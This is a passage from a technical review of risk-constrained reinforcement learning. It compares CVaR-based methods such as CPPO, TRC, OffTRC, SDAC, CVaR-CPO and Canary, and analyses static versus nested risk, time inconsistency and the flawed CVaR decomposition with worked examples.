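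The first factor is the direction that makes the episode more likely, and the second is the amount by which its cost exceeds the VaR. A step against the gradient makes the costliest episodes less likely. Episodes at or below the VaR have a weight of zero, so in a batch of 100 episodes, only about ten affect the update at α = 0.1 and about one at α = 0.01. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of this gradient grows as 1/(αN), like that of the CVaR estimate.

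Larger batches reduce the noise, but an update based only on bad episodes can still miss successful strategies, a problem Greenberg and colleagues raised in 2022. Suppose a robot drives straight through the hazard zones in 90% of episodes, which costs 100 one time in five and 0 otherwise. In the other 10% it takes a detour that always costs 10. Then 18% of episodes cost 100, so at α = 0.1 the VaR and the CVaR are both 100, and the gradient of the CVaR is zero. The CVaR only starts to fall once the robot takes the detour in more than half of its episodes. Following the gradient of the mean cost makes the detour more likely from the start, because the direct route costs 20 on average.

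*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) makes a critic usable again by adding a variable to the state. The variable starts at the threshold w from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and falls with every cost. If w is 20 and the robot incurs a cost of 30, the variable ends at −10 (ignoring discounting), and the excess of 10 counts as a single cost at the end of the episode. A critic can learn this cost from an ordinary Bellman equation. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) keeps the sampled gradient and adds a second one, computed with a network that predicts quantiles from each state.

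### CVaR-constrained PPO

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) added the sampled gradient to PPO. Its algorithm, CPPO, requires the average return of the worst episodes to stay above a minimum, and uses no separate cost. PPO's clipped objective still raises the average return, while a second term, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, makes episodes with very low returns less likely.

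A fixed minimum would soon be too easy to meet as the agent improved, so CPPO resets it after each batch. If the constraint covers the worst 10% of episodes, for example, the new minimum might be the average return of the worst 20% in the previous batch.

CPPO had a higher average return than PPO on all five simulated robots tested, over ten training runs on each. The gain ranged from 4% on Ant, which is less than the variation between runs, to 50% on Swimmer. On Swimmer and Hopper, CPPO also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or added noise to its observations. These experiments show that attention to bad episodes can make a policy more robust, but they don't test a limit on cost. When other researchers later used CPPO with cost limits, the results were much worse.

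### TRC: a tail limit inside a trust region

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, replaced the sampled tail with a critic, and the Lagrange multiplier with a trust region. One network in TRC (short for trust region CVaR) predicts the mean discounted cost-to-go from a state, $V_C(s)$. Another predicts the mean of its square, $S_C(s)$, which has its own recursion:

$$S_C(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c^2 + 2\gamma c\,V_C(s') + \gamma^2 S_C(s')\right]$$

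TRC averages the two predictions over the episodes' starting states to get the mean $J_C$ and the mean square $J_S$ of an episode's discounted cost. It then puts the mean and the standard deviation, $\sqrt{J_S - J_C^2}$, into the same Gaussian formula that WCSAC uses. WCSAC applies this formula in every stored state and averages the results, whereas TRC applies it once to the whole episode.

The algorithm has to predict how a new policy would change the CVaR before trying that policy. It uses the *advantage* $A_C(s,a)$, the extra cost that follows from action a compared with the policy's usual behaviour in state s. For a new policy π′ close to the old policy π:

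$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right]$$

A similar approximation gives $J_S(\pi')$. TRC puts both into the CVaR formula, treats the result as linear near the current policy, and looks for the step that raises the reward most without exceeding the limit or leaving the trust region. If no such step exists, it lowers the CVaR and ignores the reward. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, but the proof assumes Gaussian costs, and the algorithm drops the bound's error term to allow larger steps.

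Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's Goal task with three robots, at α = 0.125 and with a limit of 0.025 per step. TRC's robots spent 0.2% to 0.4% of their steps in hazard zones, compared with 1.1% to 2.1% for CPO, which limits the mean. A TRC policy trained in simulation also drove a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, through ten episodes without hitting anything, while CPO's policy hit an obstacle in four of ten. WCSAC's policy had no collisions either, but its return was −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC. Kim and Oh think that heavy violations early in training raised WCSAC's multiplier so much that the robot became too cautious. CPPO, applied to cost, had negative scores on both tasks where they tried it. They attribute this to noisy CVaR estimates.

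Their score exaggerates TRC's advantage, though. It is the return divided by one plus the number of violations, so a return of 25 scores 12.5 with one violation but only 0.96 with 25 violations, which is roughly what the limit allows. On average TRC scored 1.93 times as high as the next best method, mostly because of the Jackal task. In Safety Gym the ratio was between 1.06 and 1.55. The published CVaRs are also calculated with the Gaussian formula, not measured from the worst episodes.

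### Reusing old experience

TRC uses each batch for a single update, then discards it. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) adapts TRC to use a replay buffer. The resulting method, OffTRC, estimates the current policy's $J_C$ and $J_S$ from the latest steps, usually 1,000. It uses stored steps only for the correction terms, weighting each step by how likely its action is under the new policy compared with the policy that took it.

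The error in these corrections grows with the new policy's distance from both the current policy and the older policies that filled the buffer. OffTRC therefore takes smaller steps when its data are out of date. For a trust region of size δ, the permitted step shrinks to 0.38δ when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the older policies and the current one is also δ, and to 0.17δ when the divergence is 4δ.

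OffTRC and a version with α = 1, which limits only the mean, had the highest scores and the fewest total violations on all the tasks. The two had similar scores, but OffTRC had fewer violations on three of the five simulated benchmark tasks and about as many on the other two. So most of the improvement in score came from reusing data, and the tail limit mainly reduced violations.

Kim and Oh also tried treating stored data as fresh in the original TRC, and violations rose. On PointGoal, raising the number of stored steps used per update from 2,000 to 10,000 cut total violations during training from about 85,000 to 28,000, but the return fell from 17.1 to 14.6.

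### SDAC: several limits at once

A walking robot may have to stay upright, keep its body high enough and place its feet at the right moments. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023), Kim, Lee and Oh gave each of these limits its own quantile critic. Their algorithm, SDAC, computes the mean and standard deviation from all the quantiles and puts them into TRC's formula, rather than averaging the top quantiles. It therefore keeps TRC's Gaussian-style margin despite its more detailed critic. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this measure isn't coherent and may reduce uncertainty rather than risk.

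SDAC trains its critics on targets that blend predictions over many different numbers of steps, using a weight λ (unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier). A higher λ makes the targets depend more on observed costs and less on the critic's own predictions. In the paper's tests, raising λ reduced violations but also lowered the score, because the targets became noisier.

When no policy in the trust region meets every limit, SDAC looks for the smallest step that reduces all the costs that exceed their limits at once, without breaking the other limits. An older approach repaired one limit at a time. Kim and colleagues prove that SDAC's repair steps reach a safe policy in finite time, but the proof requires the constraints to be convex in the policy's parameters, which is unlikely for neural networks.

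In tests on one two-legged and two four-legged robots, SDAC met all three limits in 1.93 times fewer steps than the next best method. But this experiment used α = 1, so it did not test tail limits. On four Safety Gym tasks with a tail limit at α = 0.25, SDAC met the limit every time, with 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best method. On the CarButton task, SDAC broke the limit at α = 1, but at α = 0.25 it had the fewest violations and the highest return of any method.

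### CVaR-CPO: using the quantiles directly

CVaR-CPO, an on-policy method from 2025, does not use the Gaussian formula. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang et al., 2026) describes its design and adapts it to off-policy learning. The state includes the remaining budget e, which starts at an estimate u of the VaR and falls with every cost. A *noncrossing* quantile network predicts the distribution of future cost by adding up positive increments, so a higher quantile is never below a lower one.

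The estimate of tail cost is the average of the quantiles above e. For example, if u is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 20, then e is 5 (ignoring discounting). If the critic predicts quantiles of 0, 0, 2, 8 and 12, only 8 and 12 would take the episode into the tail, so the estimate is their average, 10.

VIA, the off-policy version by He and colleagues, doesn't use the critic to set the Lagrange multiplier, because the critic's predictions are less reliable for states visited by old policies. Instead, the multiplier rises when u plus the average cost of recent episodes exceeds the budget. This sum is a poor substitute for CVaR. If 90% of episodes cost 0 and 10% cost 100, u can settle just above 0, which makes the sum about 10. With a budget of 25, the multiplier then falls, although the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

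In simulated navigation, VIA reached the goal in 98.3% of trials, compared with 76.0% for CVaR-CPO and 88.0% for WCSAC. RCPO, which limits only the mean cost, reached it in 90.0% and had a lower mean cost than VIA (1.17 against 1.52).

### Canary: a limit that needs no assumption about shape

TRC's margin is only right if costs are Gaussian. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess replace it with one that holds for any distribution. Their method, Canary, enforces a chance constraint on the episode cost C. *Cantelli's inequality* says that for a cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any k > 0:

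$$P(C \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for k gives the limit that Canary enforces:

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha}-1} \;\le\; d$$

This has the same form as the limit in TRC and SDAC, but with a larger multiplier, especially for small α:

| Standard deviations added to the mean | α = 0.5 | α = 0.125 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
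| Gaussian CVaR (TRC, SDAC) | 0.80 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.42 |
| Cantelli (Canary) | 1.00 | 2.65 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

In their advice on choosing α, Kim and Oh treat a margin of about 1.65 standard deviations as enough to stay within the limit with 95% probability. This holds for Gaussian costs, but for an arbitrary distribution the margin guarantees only a 73% probability.

In the earlier example, the gap costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, so the mean cost is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The Cantelli bound at α = 0.1 is therefore 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, which equals the CVaR, whereas the Gaussian formula gives about 63. The bound is exact here because, among all cost distributions with the same mean and variance, the CVaR is highest for the one with two values, the higher of which has probability α.

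The Cantelli bound is the highest CVaR that a distribution with a given mean and variance can have. A policy that meets Canary's limit therefore also meets a CVaR limit with the same α and d, if the mean and variance estimates are accurate.

### Remembering past cost

A trust-region update needs quantities that add up over time steps, and the square of the episode cost doesn't. Canary solves this by recording the cost so far, y. Without discounting, a new cost c raises the squared total by c² + 2yc. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a robot's first unsafe step adds 1 and its second adds 3, for a total of 4, or 2². After 40 unsafe steps, the next one adds 81. A further violation therefore adds more to the squared total in episodes that already have a high cost.

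The ordinary state doesn't determine this amount, so Canary adds y and the current discount factor γ^t to the state. TRC doesn't need these variables because its recursion pairs each cost with later costs instead of earlier ones.

Canary then estimates the effect of a step on the mean and the mean square, as TRC does. It also requires the mean to stay within d, because the squared form of the Cantelli limit it uses doesn't distinguish a mean above the budget from one below it. If no available step meets both limits, Canary first brings the mean within budget and then tries to meet the Cantelli limit.

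Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's theory to bound how far one update can break the limits. For the mean, with trust-region size δ, the bound is:

$$\mu(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max}$$

$A_{\max}$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. The bound for the Cantelli limit has the same leading factor. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 1,400, so even an $A_{\max}$ of only 0.01 would let the mean exceed the budget by 14. Tangri and Calliess ran their experiments without discounting (γ = 1), where the bound is infinite. The theorem also does not account for errors in the estimated advantages, so it gives very little practical assurance.

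### Is Canary's estimate more stable?

The stronger argument for Canary is that its estimate is less noisy. CVaR and failure-indicator estimates depend on the few worst episodes, but Canary uses the mean and variance, which draw on every episode with any cost. If a fraction f of the N episodes in a batch have a cost, Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of Canary's estimate scales as 1/(fN), which doesn't depend on α. With 1,000 episodes, α = 0.02 and f = 0.8, about 20 episodes contribute to a CVaR estimate and 800 to Canary's.

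This advantage disappears when costs are rare. In the example with costs of 0 and 100, f is 0.1, so at α = 0.1 Canary uses no more episodes than CVaR. The proof also assumes that a few extreme episodes don't dominate the squared costs. If 99% of episodes cost 1 and 1% cost 100, f is 1, but the estimate of the mean square is about as noisy as one based on ten episodes in a thousand. In IcyLake, a task on a 4 × 4 grid, the results fit the theory well. As α shrank, the noise grew for the CVaR and indicator methods but stayed flat for Canary.

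### Canary's results and their price

Tangri and Calliess compared five methods on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. PointGoal is a rebuilt version of the Safety-Gymnasium task. In IcyLake, the agent has to avoid icy tiles. The goal was to keep the share of episodes over budget at or below 2%. Each cell gives that share for the second half of training, the share of the 30 training runs that met the 2% limit, and the return.

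| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CPO with a failure indicator | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |

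Only Canary met the limit in most runs on every task. Any policy whose true CVaR is within the limit also meets the chance constraint, so CVaR-CPO's failures on EcoAnt must come from errors in estimation or optimisation.

Canary's safety came with much lower returns. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was just as reliable and had a 60% higher return than Canary. On EcoAnt, Canary exceeded the budget in only a tenth as many episodes as the designer allowed, but it had less than half the return of CPO, which narrowly failed to meet the limit.

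Most of this loss comes from Cantelli's inequality itself. In every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal, the policy ended slightly outside the Cantelli limit, yet most of these runs met the 2% target. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At these distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation rates of at most 2.6% and 3.8%, while the measured rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. The bound was too pessimistic, but a Gaussian would predict rates of around one in a billion and one in ten million, underestimating the measured rates by a factor of tens of thousands or more.

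A method can avoid this conservatism by limiting the quantile directly. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates the quantile's gradient from samples and adjusts its updates for the uneven density of costs on either side of the quantile. In its experiments, the method met its quantile limits with higher returns than competing methods. However, a quantile limit does not bound how severe the worst episodes can be.

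### Fresh or stored experience?

On-policy methods can measure the cost of complete episodes under the current policy, which is the quantity the designer wants to limit. They also keep each policy change small. But they need a lot of data, and a tail limit makes them need even more. At α = 0.02, a batch of 50 episodes contains on average one from the tail. On a physical robot, that episode may have been a serious accident, and the algorithm discards its data after the update.

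A replay buffer keeps an accident available for many later updates, which helps explain why OffTRC had fewer violations during training than TRC. But the algorithm then has to rely on a critic trained largely on the behaviour of older policies, and such a critic can underestimate the cost, as WCSAC's Gaussian critic did on the harder tasks. OffTRC, VIA and Safe Langevin SAC all reduce this risk by using recent experience to estimate how much cost the policy incurs and stored experience to work out which actions to change.

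Direct comparisons between the two routes are scarce. Tangri and Calliess left WCSAC out of their tests because it is off-policy. Kim and Oh got poor results for WCSAC, but they used its original Gaussian version. The later version did better in Kim and colleagues' comparison with SDAC, with the highest return on two of the four Safety Gym tasks, but its cost barely changed when they lowered α from 1 to 0.25. They attribute this to WCSAC limiting the average of the CVaRs predicted from individual states rather than the CVaR of the whole episode.

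## Does limiting risk from each state limit the risk of the whole episode?

Limiting the risk from each state doesn't generally limit the risk of the whole episode. A designer's budget applies to the whole episode, but WCSAC and most methods like it limit the tail average of the cost still to come from each state. This difference would hardly matter for a limit on the mean, because means add up over time. Since tail averages don't add up this way, a limit in each state can be too loose or too strict for the episode.

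### Static and nested risk

Suppose a robot passes two gaps in an episode, and each gap independently adds a cost of 1 with probability 0.1. The total cost is 2 in 1% of episodes and 1 in 18%. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1, as in the earlier example of two independent steps.

A Bellman-style calculation applies CVaR one step at a time, working backwards. At the second gap, the worst tenth of outcomes have a cost of 1, so the value there is 1. At the first gap, the worst tenth have a cost of 1 plus the value of 1 still to come, which gives 2, although only one episode in a hundred has a cost that high. The error grows with the length of the episode. With ten such gaps, the true CVaR is 2.85, but the step-by-step calculation gives 10, the cost of an episode that happens once in ten billion.

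*Static* risk applies the risk measure once, to the total cost, and *nested* (or dynamic) risk applies it again at every stage, a distinction set out in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024). For CVaR, the nested version is:

$$\rho(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left[c + \gamma\,\rho(s',a')\right]$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the expectation. Repeated updates still converge, and some optimal policy still depends only on the current state. However, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) points out that the result is hard to interpret. A designer who wants the worst tenth of episodes to average at most 25 cannot express that as a nested limit.

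Nested risk can also underestimate the risk of the whole episode. Suppose a robot goes through two doorways with a 20% chance of a crash at each, and a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The robot crashes in 36% of episodes, so the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. In the nested calculation, the value at the second doorway is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At the first, the worst half of outcomes consists of crashes (20%) and safe passages with a value of 0.4 (30%), which gives (0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.64. Lim and Malik give examples of nested risk being too high and too low, so keeping it below a limit doesn't guarantee that the static risk is below that limit.

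### Time inconsistency

Static CVaR is *time-inconsistent*. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) explains that optimising the worst 10% of outcomes from a later state may not improve the worst 10% from the start of the episode.

Suppose a robot makes a delivery in two legs. The first leg costs 10 with probability 0.2. For the second, the robot can take a shortcut, which also costs 10 with probability 0.2, or a detour, which always costs 9. At the start of the second leg, the detour looks safer because its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 9, while the shortcut's is 10. Over the whole episode, taking the shortcut costs 20 in 4% of episodes and 10 in 32%, so the CVaR is 14. Taking the detour costs 19 in 20% of episodes, so the CVaR is 19. A robot that picks the option with the lower CVaR in every state therefore ends up with a higher CVaR over the whole episode.

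Many distributional algorithms choose actions this way. Lim and Malik proved that the rule can fail to find either the static optimum or the nested one, even when the best policy depends only on the current state, as it does here.

### What does WCSAC limit?

WCSAC's critic learns the distribution of the whole cost-to-go under the current policy, so it avoids the compounding that turned 1.1 into 2. Without discounting, its CVaR at the start of an episode would equal the static CVaR from that starting state. But the algorithm discounts future costs, applies the same limit in all the states it draws from the buffer, and leaves out the cost the robot has already incurred.

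Suppose that in one episode out of ten, the robot has used 20 of its cost budget of 25 by the halfway point. The state doesn't record this, so the limit on the discounted cost-to-go is still about 2.5. If the robot then incurs a cost of 0.025 at every step, its discounted cost-to-go is 2.5, which is within the limit. But the remaining 500 steps add 12.5, so the episode ends with a total cost of 32.5. Since a tenth of episodes end like this, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is at least 32.5. To stay within the budget, the robot would have to keep its remaining cost to 5.

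Averaging over states can hide much more risk. Suppose one layout in ten is so cramped that the robot always incurs a cost of 100, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, and it incurs none in the other layouts. If the state shows which kind of layout the robot is in, no randomness is left, so the CVaR of the discounted cost-to-go is about 10 in the cramped layout and 0 elsewhere, at any α. The average over the batch is about 1, which is below the limit of 2.5, so the safety weight λ falls even though the worst tenth of episodes each incur a cost of 100. The average CVaR equals the mean cost-to-go here because the CVaR in each state covers only the randomness that the state doesn't reveal. Safety Gym changes its layout with every episode, so part of its tail risk comes from differences between layouts. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation of why lowering α hardly changed WCSAC's cost.

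In other tasks the same rule is too strict. Suppose the robot passes ten gaps, 100 steps apart, and each has a 0.1 probability of incurring a cost of 8. The worst tenth of episodes incur this cost 2.85 times on average, for a total of 22.8, which is within the budget of 25. But the CVaR of the cost-to-go is at least about 8 just before a gap, and it averages at least 5, twice the limit, over the 100 steps leading up to the gap. The algorithm therefore raises λ, and the robot gives up reward for safety that the budget doesn't require. The limit also doesn't loosen for a robot that has reached the late part of the episode without incurring any cost.

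This could help explain why both versions of WCSAC left more of the budget unused as α fell in the one-peak version of SpyGame, whose independent missions resemble these gaps. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile critics make larger errors in the tail than in the mean, but a limit in each state would produce the same pattern even with a perfect critic.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation calls for a limit at the starting states, but they sample states from the buffer instead. They argue that this is valid if discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because every visited state can then count as the start of a new problem. The buffer holds states from older policies, but they expect this mismatch to shrink during training. They also say the method works well in practice even when these conditions don't hold.

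The defence makes sense for a robot that works without a natural end point, because its designer may well want the risk over the next hundred steps to be small regardless of what happened before. It doesn't fit a budget for a whole episode. A 1,000-step episode in Safety Gym is about ten times as long as the critic's effective horizon at γ = 0.99, so the condition on length arguably holds, but limits over stretches of about a hundred steps still don't amount to a limit on the tail of the episode's total cost.

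### Putting past cost into the state

An agent can pursue a static limit if it remembers how much cost it has incurred. As with the on-policy methods, adding the remaining part of Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold w to the state lets an ordinary critic learn the mean excess over w. The critic can then give different values to the robot that has used 20 out of 25 and one that has used nothing, because their states differ. An optimal policy for CVaR needs no other information about the past.

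Bäuerle and Ott developed this approach in 2011. As Lim and Malik describe it, the algorithm fixes w, finds the policy with the lowest mean excess, sets w to the VaR of that policy's cost, and repeats. With discounting, a cost c changes the remaining threshold from w to (w − c)/γ, because later costs are then discounted relative to the next step.

This alternation can stall. If the current policy always has a total cost of 10, then w is 10. A policy whose total cost is always 5 has the same mean excess over w, zero, so the objective doesn't favour the better policy. Searching over many values of w avoids the problem but takes more computation. Learning with the larger state also takes more data, since the agent may have to experience the same transition many times with different amounts of the threshold left.

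Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, keep the threshold fixed at the budget d. They add the accumulated cost to the state and subtract a penalty of λ from the reward for every unit of cost beyond d. They prove that an optimal policy for this problem is also optimal under some limit β on the mean excess:

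$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-d,\,0)\right] \le \beta$$

The limit β approaches zero as λ grows. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint, which isn't quite right, but setting w = d in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns it into a bound on CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

At α = 0.1, a designer who wants a CVaR of at most 25 could penalize cost beyond 20 and keep the mean excess at or below 0.5. No formula gives the λ that achieves this exactly, so the designer has to find it by trial.

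Learning is still hard when the agent can track its past cost. Following a method called Sauté RL, Tetteh and Fleming added the unused share of the budget to the state on PointGoal1 and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out. None of the four settings they tried brought the tail of the cost distribution within the budget, and return fell towards zero as the penalties became stricter.

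### The disputed decomposition

Accumulated cost has no natural upper limit, which makes it an inconvenient state variable. Chow and colleagues used the level of α instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their starting point is a decomposition of CVaR over the possible next states:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z \mid s) = \max_{\xi}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\xi(s')\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(s')}(Z \mid s')$$

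Here Z is the total cost from s onwards. The weights ξ are those of the adversary described earlier, so none exceeds 1/α. Unlike in nested risk, α changes during the episode.

In the example with two gaps, the adversary puts all the weight on episodes with bad luck at the first gap. That state has probability 0.1, so its weight is 10, and the level there becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1. At level 1 the CVaR is the mean, which is 0.1 for the second gap. The total is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is correct.

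The decomposition is correct for a policy whose actions don't depend on the level. Chow and colleagues also used it to search for the best policy, by choosing the best action for every combination of state and level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this search can fail, however finely the algorithm divides the levels.

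In their counterexample, restated here as costs, an agent starts in one of two places with equal probability. In place A it can accept a fixed cost of 100, or gamble on a cost of 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In place B the cost is always 90. At α = 0.5, the fixed cost gives a CVaR of 100. With the gamble, the worst half of outcomes consists of the 20% that cost 150 and another 30% that cost 90, so the CVaR is 114. The best possible CVaR is therefore 100, but the procedure arrives at 96, which no policy can achieve.

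The procedure gets the order of the choices wrong. It lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has set the weights, and hence the level, but in reality the agent has to commit to a policy first, and the worst weights follow from that policy. The order matters in place A because the gamble, with its mean of 60, is the better action when the level is high, while the fixed cost is better when the level is low. The error always makes the tail look better than it is, which is dangerous in a safety method.

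It can also lead to a bad decision. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, with three actions and α = 0.5, the procedure predicts an average return of 100 in the worst half of outcomes. The action it selects achieves only 0, while another would have achieved 50. They show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large and occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. Several later algorithms had relied on the same step. Methods that track the accumulated cost or reward are unaffected. A similar decomposition does find the best policy for VaR.

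Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to policies whose actions depend on the level. For such a policy, there may be no consistent set of levels that both reproduces the true worst case and leads to the actions the policy takes. They also showed that a single policy of this kind cannot always be optimal for every starting α. In the problem with three actions, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all arrive in the same state at level 0.5, but each must take a different action there.

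Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each α a designer cares about. Their proof covers policies that depend only on the state and the current level, so it doesn't rule out giving the policy the original α as a fixed input, as Tang and colleagues did for their simulated cars.

### Correcting the critic's choice of action

Lim and Malik repair distributional learning without adding anything to the critic's input. The critic still learns one distribution for each state and action, but the algorithm no longer picks the next action by its CVaR. It picks the action with the lowest mean excess over the remaining threshold:

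$$a' = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(Z(s',a) - \frac{w-c}{\gamma},\; 0\right)\right]$$

In the delivery example, the starting threshold is 10, the VaR of the better plan. If the first leg costs 10, the remaining threshold is 0. The mean excess is then 2 for the shortcut and 9 for the detour, so the robot takes the shortcut, as the plan requires. If the first leg costs nothing, neither option can exceed the remaining 10, so both are equally good for the tail. The robot risks the shortcut after a costly first leg because the episode is already in the tail, where every further unit of cost counts in full, and the best it can do is minimise the mean of the remaining cost.

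In experiments on synthetic and real data, Lim and Malik's new update produced policies with a better CVaR than the usual rule did. They proved only that the correct distributions are a fixed point of the new update, meaning that further updates leave them unchanged. The proof assumes that there is a single optimal policy, that it depends only on the current state, and that the thresholds used in training suit it. Whether learning reaches this fixed point from any starting guess is still unknown, although it did so on their simple test problems. If the best policy depends on past cost, one distribution per state and action is not enough in general.

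### Which methods have convergence guarantees?

Lim and Malik's correction optimises the CVaR of the return and has no separate cost limit. TQL, the method in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023), also optimises a risk measure of the return without a separate cost limit. The paper proves that TQL converges to the optimal policy for all distortion risk measures, which include CVaR.

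A limit on cost makes guarantees harder to obtain, and WCSAC has no guarantees. SRCPO, a 2024 method by Kim, Cho and colleagues, covers limits on *spectral* risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. An outer loop adjusts the variables that define the risk measure, and an inner loop finds the best policy for them. It provably converges to an optimum for problems small enough to store in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

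Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove results for a wider class of risk measures and for agents with neural networks. An *optimised certainty equivalent* replaces the tail term in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a general function g:

$$\min_{w}\left\{w + \mathbb{E}\left[g(C-w)\right]\right\}$$

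CVaR is the case g(x) = max(x, 0)/α. For a fixed w and Lagrange multiplier, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward, so PPO or any other standard algorithm can handle it. An outer loop then adjusts w and the multiplier in small steps.

Lee and colleagues show that this Lagrangian form is equivalent to the original problem if, for every threshold near the best one, some policy stays strictly within the limits. With neural networks, a small gap remains, and its size depends on how closely the network can represent any policy. They also prove that the outer loop converges, though possibly to a local optimum rather than the best solution, if the objective is smooth and the inner algorithm nearly solves its problem every time. The bound on the number of iterations is loose. Halving the target error can multiply it by 256, and each iteration includes a full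 run of the inner algorithm.

The more important restriction is that C in this method is the cost of a single time step, not of an episode. For a graded cost such as speed, limiting the CVaR of C limits the most dangerous moments. With the usual cost of 0 or 1, it is just a stricter limit on the mean, as with a single failure. Suppose one policy has a total cost of 100 in a tenth of its 1,000-step episodes and 0 in the rest, while another has a total cost of 10 in every episode. Without discounting, 1% of steps are unsafe under both policies, so at α = 0.1 both have a per-step CVaR of 0.1, but the episode CVaR is 100 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

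On four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot, the method reduced the average cost to zero, compared with 38 to 207 for PPO without a limit. Return fell from 21.9 to 13.6 on Goal and from 24.3 to 2.6 on Button, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on Push. These averages come from the last ten evaluation episodes. A policy that incurs cost in one episode out of ten would have a 35% chance of incurring none in ten episodes, so these results are little evidence about the tail.

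Researchers also continue to study the theory of nested risk, because its Bellman equation makes it easier to analyse. For example, *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies how much data an agent needs when it reapplies these risk measures at every step.

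## Can a safety critic prevent accidents while the agent is still learning?

A safety critic can reduce accidents during training but can't prevent all of them, because it learns to predict failures from examples of failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal has to fail a few times. Yang and colleagues accept the same limitation for WCSAC. A designer can still let the failures happen somewhere harmless, such as in a simulator, or make the agent more cautious where the critic has little data.

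As the agent becomes safer, it has fewer accidents to learn from, and new safe steps push the old accidents out of its limited replay buffer. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore keep unsafe steps in a separate, smaller buffer and draw part of every batch from it. Their method uses the robot's known equations of motion to turn each proposed action into one that should keep the predicted CVaR below a threshold. In simulated air hockey, it was safer than the other learning methods but improved more slowly, because it only gradually widened the region it treated as safe. The robot still had to visit unsafe states to train the critic, so Günster and colleagues consider training directly on real robots difficult.

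### Random outcomes and missing data

In the earlier example, a robot driving through a gap got stuck one time in ten. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so more data won't remove it, but CVaR handles it well.

Suppose there is a ramp beside the gap that the robot has never used. A quantile critic still returns a full set of quantiles for the ramp, extrapolated from the flat floor, and they may all be zero. The predicted CVaR is then zero at every α, even if the ramp always tips the robot over. Lowering α doesn't account for this epistemic uncertainty, because CVaR only averages over outcomes that the critic already predicts.

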